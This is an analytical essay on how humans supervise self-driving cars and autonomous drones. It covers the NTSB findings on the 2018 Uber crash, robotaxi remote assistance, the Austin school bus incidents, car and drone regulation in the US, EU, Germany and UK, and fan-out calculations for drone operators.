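*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The board investigates accidents but cannot regulate or prosecute. The car, a Volvo with Uber's prototype driving system, was travelling at night on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk.

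| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's system | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 71 km/h | Has not detected her | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects her and classes her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", either standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
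| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Reclassifies her as a bicycle that is standing still | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
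| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Disengages because the operator steers | Steers left |
| 0.7 after | 60 km/h | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians.

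Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, and it gave the system time to check the hazard again or the operator time to take over. The operator got no signal that the delay had begun. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

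When the system predicted the collision, the car had about 22 metres left, and police tests of its braking on that road suggest it needed about 21 to stop. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even without the delay the car was unlikely to stop completely, but it would have hit Herzberg much more slowly or missed her as she walked on.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's movements, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get past. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that the standard car either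 avoided the dummy or slowed a good deal before hitting it.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was where a driver would normally look. The Board calculated that the operator could have stopped in time if she had braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. She seems to have had longer than that, because the Board appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking time, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. Volvo's simulations also suggest that she could have avoided the crash without stopping completely.

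### How Uber supervised its operators

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed a three-week training programme and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She had never received a reprimand, and the company had given her a performance reward the previous autumn.

Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

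A camera in the car recorded all this, but Uber's managers seldom watched such footage unless somebody had reported a problem, and the Board found no sign that they had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and its managers checked too little footage to know whether many others had broken the ban.

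Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road and another to make notes about the system on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard, because a second person can spot hazards and discourage the operator from watching television.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

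In Arizona, having a human supervisor on board exempted a self-driving car from review. An order the governor issued on 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement that, among other things, the car could stop itself safely if its system failed. Uber was testing with a person inside, so it submitted nothing. The statement might not have changed much, since the state had no process for checking whether it was true.

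Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A carmaker could hardly impose such measures on its customers, and they are the best reason to expect more of a paid supervisor. But Uber also had cameras, rules and training before the crash, and they achieved little because hardly anyone enforced the rules.

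### The criminal case and the "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson (2023) reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website.

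*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility for an accident to a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry.

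Parts of the Tempe case fit this description. Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay and disabled Volvo's brakes, and its managers removed the second operator and did not watch the videos. Vasquez had no control over those decisions, but she was the only person prosecutors charged.

The reply is that Vasquez did control what mattered most that night, because she could watch the road and brake. Watching the road was her job, and Uber had trained her to do it and forbidden her to use her phone. The brake pedal worked, and an attentive operator would probably have pressed it in time. The law journal article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. But Vasquez had only about a second because she had been looking down, and the Board found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds.

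The reply is right about Vasquez. The Board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and drifting attention is unsurprising given the experiments on supervising drivers. But someone who starts a television show before driving onto a public road has done more than let their attention drift. Elish's idea would apply much better to an operator who had watched the road throughout and braked half a second late.

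Uber's arrangement was unsound even though she was guilty. The company relied on one person to catch whatever the software missed, a job that people are known to do badly, and rarely checked whether she was doing it. Whatever a prosecutor concludes about whether an operator broke the law, an authority deciding how much review a test car needs has to ask how often operators like her will fail. A conviction may deter some of them from using their phones, but it won't prevent failures by those who are looking at the road and respond too late.

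### What a remote assistant can and cannot do

Companies that run driverless taxis have replaced the supervisor in the car with a worker in an office, usually called a remote assistant, whom the car can contact. Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which the worker steers, accelerates and brakes over a radio link.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants respond to requests for information from its cars and do not continuously watch a car or group of cars. The car's software can use or reject their advice. A separate team in the United States handles more complex work, such as dealing with the emergency services after a crash. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff could also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to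 get out of a traffic lane, but that Waymo told Congress this had never happened outside training.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gave a similar account in answer to a senator's questions. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's staff cannot drive a lorry remotely, and that a lorry getting no reply from them must still be able to act safely on its own, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

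A remote assistant of this kind therefore does not supervise the car in the sense of watching and correcting it. The assistant steps in only if the software detects a problem or registers that it is uncertain. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, as Uber's did with Herzberg for several seconds, it does not request help and the assistant does not intervene. Remote assistants mainly help after accidents and when a car has stopped because its software cannot determine how to proceed. The NTSB reported that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant had no part in the braking before the collision.

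This arrangement avoids the problem that Mackworth and Bainbridge described, because nobody has to watch a reliable machine continuously in case it fails. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Shifts that long would be a terrible idea for a test driver, but less obviously so for someone answering requests.

### Staffing, location and delay

Most of the public evidence about these workers comes from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the figures change quickly and are not comparable between companies. These are weak reasons to withhold the figures, though they are fair reasons to explain them carefully.

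Waymo's staffing figures at least set an upper limit. In February it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides:

70 × 24 × 7 × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

So assistants can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride, including time spent waiting for the next request. This supports Waymo's statement that the assistants are not secretly driving the cars, but they could still answer a short question or two on every trip.

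A small staff can also become overloaded when many cars need help at once. Waymo's software could handle dead traffic lights but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo said that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a surge of these requests caused a backlog that added to the delays.

The companies' answers to Markey on location and delay were more informative:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
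| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | United States | No figure |
| May Mobility | United States | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | United States | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | United States | No figure |
| Waymo | Half in the United States, half abroad | 150 in the United States, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo's overseas staff, who include workers in the Philippines, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects both to the use of overseas staff and to the lack of an American licence requirement. His concern about licences seems reasonable, since road rules differ between countries and an assistant may have to interpret them.

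Delays in the connection between a car and its remote assistant matter less than Markey's report suggests, at least for advice. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. This is a serious handicap for someone trying to steer it, and Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But a car that needs advice has often stopped already, and the assistant probably needs several seconds to look at the scene, so a difference of a tenth of a second is unimportant.

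Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has called for federal oversight of these workers. His office said he would introduce a bill with standards for their location, qualifications and delay, and a duty to report. The reporting duty would probably be the most useful part, because without it nobody outside the companies can say how often the workers' advice is wrong.

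### The school buses in Austin

The clearest public example of wrong advice comes from Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction. The bus's lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

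Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed it, but nobody was hurt.

In this case the car was doing the right thing until a person intervened. The Board has not published what the assistant could see or how long they took to answer, and those details seem more likely to explain the mistake than the two possibilities Markey raises in his report, which are that the assistant had no American licence and that a slow connection supplied outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, and it was mainly Waymo's overseas staff who lacked American licences. Waymo's usual delay within the United States is 150 milliseconds, and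 the bus was standing still with its signals on.

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall. The assurance is least useful when the software cannot resolve a question itself, because it is much harder to build a car that can detect a wrong answer to such a question. The Waymo requested help because its software could not reliably determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

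Elish's term "moral crumple zone" also fits the assistant better than it fits Vasquez. The assistant seems to have had one question to answer about a scene hundreds of miles away, and no control over when the car sent the question or how it was worded.

Most of what is known about the Austin incidents does not involve remote staff. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases that school year in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus. The company then recalled its cars to update the software, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The January incidents happened after the recall, as did another on 25 March, which the Board added to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school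 bus*.

Waymo replied that none of the incidents had caused a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, so the human standard may well be low, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to compare the two. Waymo would need to show in what share of encounters with a school bus its cars pass it, and the same figure for human drivers.

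The Board has not yet determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Tesla's monitors and the Cybercab

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These "safety monitors" could stop the car, but the steering wheel and pedals were on the other side. Stopping the car is enough for some errors, such as edging towards a reversing van. It helps less when the car swerves, or when stopping is itself the mistake, for instance on a level crossing. In January 2026 Tesla began running some of its Austin cars without a monitor.

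Tesla's remote staff have more control over cars than Waymo's. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). A low limit makes sense, because a car at that speed travels only about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. But Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is low enough.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Even an attentive passenger or monitor on board could not take over the driving in an emergency, so any human correction has to come from outside the car.

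The same day, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. NHTSA wants to know how far that claim depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards do not apply.

Many federal safety standards assume that a car has a driver. Tesla could argue that a standard for how a brake pedal must work is irrelevant to a car with no pedal. That may well be correct for some standards, and NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any rule. Still, it would be odd if human supervision kept a Level 2 car outside California's permit rule and the lack of any way for a human to drive kept a Cybercab outside parts of the federal standards.

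NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate a petition's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petitioner supplied three videos. If the allegation is true, the cars are making an error that remote assistance is badly suited to catching, because nothing would prompt a car that has misread the speed limit to request help.

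### The remaining human duty in California, Germany and the UK

California requires a particular person to watch the road only while a company tests with someone in the driver's seat. Once the seat is empty, the duties fall on the company that holds the permit, which must keep a communication link to the car and train the staff who use it. The 2026 rules treat remote drivers separately from remote assistants and give the company 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice, which solves the problem of having no driver to fine.

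Germany instead requires a human supervisor for every driverless car in operation. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, assigns "technical supervision" to a natural person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. This person does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and supply the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also switch the system off when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has made an emergency stop. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that somebody carries out these tasks.

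On paper, this is close to what Waymo's assistants do. The German legislators went further by making it a legal requirement that the car refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and stop safely instead. This should help when the car can detect the danger. It might not have helped in Austin, where the car had difficulty recognising the situation, unless its makers had programmed it to wait whenever it was uncertain about a school bus.

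The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving much as California does. A car drives itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs a supervisor like Vasquez therefore does not count as self-driving, and the person at the wheel remains an ordinary driver with a driver's full liability.

If the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driving position becomes the "user-in-charge". They may stop watching the road and are generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, for which the company behind the system is responsible. The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over if the car issues a "transition demand". The immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, but the car must still be able to handle safely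 a user who does not respond. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the car.

This addresses Elish's worry more directly than the other two laws, because it prevents prosecutors from blaming a person for errors that person was not legally required to watch for. This protection depends largely on how long the handover lasts. Some drivers in Pipkorn's study needed up to 15 seconds to start watching the road properly again, so a user who becomes liable after ten seconds could be legally in charge of the car before they are ready to drive it.

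## Drones whose pilot could intervene

In California and the UK, a car's legal status depends on whether somebody has to watch it. The EU applies a weaker test to drones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (European Commission, 2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that takes off, follows a route, photographs a roof and lands by itself is therefore not autonomous if its pilot has a working control to stop or redirect it. The definition does not require the pilot to use that control or to watch the drone.

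### Which flights need no prior review

The regulation sorts drone flights into three categories by risk:

| Category | What the operator needs beforehand | Which flights belong there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | No authorisation or declaration | Drone under 25 kg, within 120 metres of the ground and in the pilot's sight, at a safe distance from people, dropping nothing and carrying no dangerous goods |
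| Specific | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment; for some standard types of flight, a declaration | Flights that break any limit of the open category |
| Certified | A certified drone and operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot | The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers |

An annex to the regulation excludes autonomous drones from the open category by requiring the pilot to "have the ability to maintain control" during the flight. An operator who cannot meet a requirement in that part of the annex needs an authorisation. The category's general conditions do not mention autonomy, but the guidance in *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), states explicitly that autonomous operations are not allowed in the category.

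An operator who loses access to the open category has to do a good deal more work, describing the flight, identifying the risks on the ground and in the air, and proposing measures to reduce them. This risk assessment covers factors such as the number of people below, other air traffic and the chance of human error. It must aim for a level of safety equivalent to that of manned aviation. The national authority then judges whether the measures are good enough.

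EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) explains why autonomous drones need more verification than the open category provides for. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set before take-off, and the pilot has to deal with any event it wasn't programmed for. An autonomous drone has to deal with those events itself, and its ability to do so has to be verified.

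That is a sensible reason, but it does not quite match the legal definition. In the same answer, EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. The regulation contains no such condition, so even a crude drone that follows a list of waypoints is legally autonomous if it has no override. A sophisticated drone with a button that makes it land is not legally autonomous. Its manufacturer could improve the software until the pilot had almost nothing to do, and the drone would stay in the open category as long as the button worked.

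### When the pilot cannot intervene after all

When a drone loses its radio link, its pilot can no longer intervene, and many drones are programmed to fly home. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) does not count this phase of flight as an autonomous operation, nor one in which an emergency procedure has left the pilot unable to change the drone's course. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, guidance from the British aviation regulator, the UK CAA, makes the same exclusions.

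The exception for lost links is hard to avoid, because if every lost link made a flight autonomous, no operator could know beforehand which category a flight belonged to. But it means that a drone gets lighter treatment because it has a pilot, even though that pilot may be unable to intervene when something goes wrong. The open category also limits the damage by keeping drones fairly light, low and close to the pilot.

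In "follow-me" mode, a drone trails its pilot automatically, for instance to film her skiing. The regulation exempts this mode from the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight, and in one part of the open category the drone may follow at up to 50 metres. The skier counts as able to intervene because she could stop and reach for the controller. But she is watching the slope, so she would probably not notice that the drone behind her was heading for a chairlift until it hit.

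### What the open category asks of the pilot

Except in follow-me mode, the pilot's duties are more demanding than the definition suggests. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, scan the sky for other aircraft and end the flight if it endangers anyone. EASA adds that the pilot should concentrate on the drone, fly only one at a time and not fly while driving. Pilots of most drones must take an online course and score at least 75% on a 40-question multiple-choice exam, but pilots of the lightest drones need only read the instructions.

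A pilot who follows these rules is better placed to intervene than a Level 2 driver. Most small drones can hover, so the pilot can often stop the drone in mid-air and think. Flights are also short, which leaves less time for attention to decline as it did in the vigilance experiments.

The pilot's reaction time still matters near people. If a stranger walks into the flying area, EASA suggests keeping the drone at least as far away as it would travel in two seconds at full speed, with a minimum of 30 metres. For a drone that can fly at 20 metres per second, that is 40 metres. Drivers in the pooled experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and the same drone would cover 54 metres in that time. A pilot who is already steering by hand should be quicker than those drivers, but one who has been watching an automatic flight may not be. EASA also asks the pilot to keep the drone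 at least as far away horizontally as it is high, which provides more distance when it is flying high.

Avoiding a helicopter takes longer. If a manned aircraft passes at low altitude, the pilot should immediately bring the drone down, for example to below 10 metres, and keep it at least 500 metres from the aircraft. A drone descending from 100 metres at 5 metres per second needs 18 seconds to reach 10 metres, and a helicopter flying at 200 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. To keep the 500-metre distance, the pilot therefore has to react when the helicopter is about 1.5 kilometres away. Pilots can often do this because helicopters are loud, but they would not hear a glider approaching.

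### Part 107: one certificated pilot for each drone

American rules also require a pilot who can intervene. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Someone with a remote pilot certificate must command each flight and be able to direct the drone. Either that pilot and the person at the controls, who are often the same person, or a separate visual observer must watch the drone throughout the flight. A person may command only one drone at a time.

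The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the word "autonomous" differently from the EU. Its Advisory Circular 107-2A (2021) uses the term for a flight in which the pilot enters a plan and the drone's autopilot carries it out. The pilot must still be able to change the route or altitude or order the drone to land immediately, and may do this by sending a command instead of using the control sticks. The EU would call this an "automatic" flight. Both authorities allow much the same kind of flight under different names, so the label "autonomous" on a drone marketed in the US indicates little about its legal status in Europe.

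The FAA can waive both the line-of-sight rule and the limit of one drone per person. In January 2021 it let American Robotics fly inspection drones from a weatherproof box with nobody at the site. A remote pilot did the pre-flight checks, and the system used acoustic sensors to detect approaching aircraft. The pilot could still intervene, but only by sending a command over a network to a drone that nobody could see.

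Companies have had to apply for such permissions case by case. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, a paper on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, describes the result as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has slowed the business. The process is slow, but it gives the FAA a chance to look at each unusual operation before it starts.

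### Part 108: supervisors without a pilot's certificate

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal to replace this patchwork with a general rule, Part 108, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The rule would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the Part 107 limit, to fly beyond the line of sight at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2025). Each company would need an FAA permit or certificate for work such as package delivery, farming or surveying.

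Under the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), drones would have no pilot in the usual sense. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for a company's flights as a whole, and a "flight coordinator" would oversee drones in the air. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The drones would fly themselves, and people would give several of them high-level commands, such as to land. Responsibility for safety would move from an individual pilot to the company.

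The drones themselves would get a new kind of review, in which the manufacturer declares that the design meets technical standards accepted by the FAA, and the FAA accepts or rejects the declaration. This is much lighter than the type certification required for a conventional aircraft. But Part 107 requires no airworthiness approval, because it relies on the pilot and on limits to where and how the drone flies. For a small drone, Part 108 would therefore remove the certificated pilot and add a check on the machine. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the machine is exempt from review because a human supervises it.

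A critic can object that manual control is a safety backstop, because a skilled pilot might still prevent an accident when the software fails in a situation its designers did not foresee. Without manual control, only more automation can handle such a failure.

The FAA reasons that manual control can add risk. A person who takes over a drone several kilometres away has to work out where it is and what it is doing, and may then steer it into something the automation would have avoided. If the system handles the flying, the staff do not need the skills required for a pilot's certificate.

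The FAA seems to have the better argument about sudden faults. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for those, and the driving experiments show how slowly people react when they have been trusting a machine. The argument is less convincing for problems that develop slowly, such as a drone that keeps circling a closed landing site until its battery runs low. A person could help there, but commanding the drone to land somewhere else would work as well as steering it with a joystick. The harder problem is noticing in time, which depends on how many drones the coordinator is watching.

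### Right of way and the final rule

Part 108 would also change right-of-way rules so that some manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to the drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

European guidance is based on the opposite assumption. EASA gives the drone's pilot primary responsibility for avoiding a collision, because the crew of a manned aircraft may be unable to see something so small. The drone is still hard to see when it flies beyond its operator's sight. If the manned aircraft broadcasts nothing, the drone may not detect it either, and the duty to avoid a collision then falls on its pilot, who has little chance of seeing the drone. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.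 A later report by the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

On 3 December 2026, Ryan reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December. The text could still differ from the proposal, but probably not by much. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the rule would be very close to what the public had already seen. He said it was delayed because the transportation secretary did not want to lock the industry into particular technologies.

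### Fan-out: how many drones one person can handle

Researchers studying human control of robots call the number of machines one person can manage the "fan-out". *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) relates fan-out to neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person needs to set it right again.

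fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. While one drone flies unattended, the operator has time to deal with six others before the first needs attention again.

This is an upper limit, and a generous one. It assumes that the drones need attention in turn, at perfectly regular intervals, and that the operator never pauses. Suppose instead that the same times are only averages and that the requests come at random. Standard queueing theory then gives the following waits:

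| Drones | Chance that a drone needing attention has to wait | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 28% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 53% | 8 seconds |
| 7 | 74% | 16 seconds |

The calculation assumes exponentially distributed times, and the average includes requests that the operator handles immediately. With seven drones, nearly three in four requests wait in a queue. The operator is still busy only 81% of the time, so a manager looking at the workload might think there was room for another drone.

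A 16-second wait is harmless if the drone can hover but matters a great deal if it is drifting towards a power line. Adding a drone can therefore lower the intervention rate even if the operator stays just as attentive.

The formula does not hold when several drones need help at once. If all seven do, the operator reaches the last one after 60 seconds. If each drone stays safe for 15 seconds after the trouble starts, the operator reaches the first immediately and the second after 10 seconds, but is too late for the other five. The operator could have caught any of these failures on its own, but catches only 29% of them when they happen together.

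Drones in one fleet are likely to get into trouble at the same time, because they share the weather, the software and often the radio network. Waymo's remote assistants had this problem when the power failed in San Francisco and many cars needed help at once. One pilot can handle many more drones if a single command, such as an order to land, can make them all safe, but there has to be somewhere safe for all of them to come down.

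### Experiments with several drones at once

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested the fan-out formula with simulated drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They argued that the formula leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator, and added it to the interaction time. In the example above, an average wait of 10 seconds would cut the fan-out from seven to four:

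60 ÷ (10 + 10) + 1 = 4

Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator's attention lowered estimates of how many drones a person could control by up to 67%. The main cause, ahead of queues, was loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention.

The simulations also included highly automated drones that act on their own unless the operator objects. Of the arrangements simulated, this is the closest to what Part 108 describes. It should shorten the queues, but capacity was still 36% below the estimate that left out waiting. The simulated missions were military, so the percentages may not apply to parcel delivery. The cause probably applies there too, because an operator watching a dozen icons on a screen can overlook one.

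Automation does help pilots. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one and then two simulated drones. Pilots did better when an autopilot took over the steering, and also when an audible alert told them about system faults. The alert addressed the problem that Cummings and Mitchell later found to be the largest, but it works only for faults the drone can detect in itself.

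Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report more optimistic evidence in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In field exercises for the American defence research agency, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles. That person's workload, estimated from physiological sensors, sometimes crossed the overload threshold, but only briefly.

So one person can assign tasks to a hundred machines, but the exercises provide much less evidence that one person can rescue any of them when they fail. A vehicle that breaks down on a closed training site harms nobody, and the rest of the swarm can carry on without it. A delivery company cannot accept such failures, because its drones would come down on public streets. To find out how many drones a coordinator can safely watch, an authority would need to stage failures, including some that happen simultaneously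 and some that trigger no alarm, and count how many the coordinator catches in time.

### The Docklands light show

On 14 July 2023 a company launched about 500 drones over the harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, for a light show ahead of the women's football World Cup. More than 400 were lost, most of them in the water. Nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind had been stronger than the drones could withstand.

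In some drone shows, each drone follows its own preloaded path. The pilot starts the show, watches the swarm on a ground station and can stop the show. Under the EU's definition, this is not an autonomous operation because the pilot can intervene.

The pilot could probably have done little for individual drones once the wind had blown them out of position. At 10 seconds each, attending to 400 drones would take 67 minutes, far longer than their batteries last. The pilot could have quickly sent one command to the whole swarm, but drones that cannot hold their position against the wind cannot reliably fly back to their launch pads either, and landing where they were would have put them in the harbour.

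The useful intervention was to cancel the launch, or to stop it while most of the drones were still on the ground. That required someone who knew the wind speed at the height of the show, which can be much greater than at ground level, and who was willing to disappoint a crowd. An automatic check that blocks the launch above a set wind speed would be more dependable than a pilot who has 500 drones to prepare.

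Choosing the harbour as the site and keeping spectators back did more for public safety than the pilot could, because the drones fell where there were no people. European authorities look at such measures when they review a flight in the specific category. An operation of this kind therefore gets its most valuable protection from that review, which a "supervised" drone in the open category avoids.

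### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs up to about 38 kg, too heavy to fly under Part 107. Amazon operates as an air carrier under separate FAA approvals, which since 2024 have let it fly beyond the line of sight. The drone steers itself and avoids obstacles with its own sensors, while staff oversee flights remotely.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and that it would inspect the landscape more thoroughly for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the drones worked as designed and still hit the crane, the design depended on someone supplying the crane's location.

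A remote supervisor would have had to know about the crane to prevent the first collision. A map showing only the drone's position would not have revealed it, and even a camera feed would have left little time to react. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 200 metres in about seven seconds, and a person watching several drones may not be looking at the right one.

The supervisor had a better chance of preventing the second collision. A drone one minute behind at that speed is still 1.7 kilometres away. Once the first drone stopped reporting, the supervisor could order the next one to hold or turn back, even without knowing what had happened to the first. With a gap of a few seconds, the order would come too late unless the system gave it automatically.

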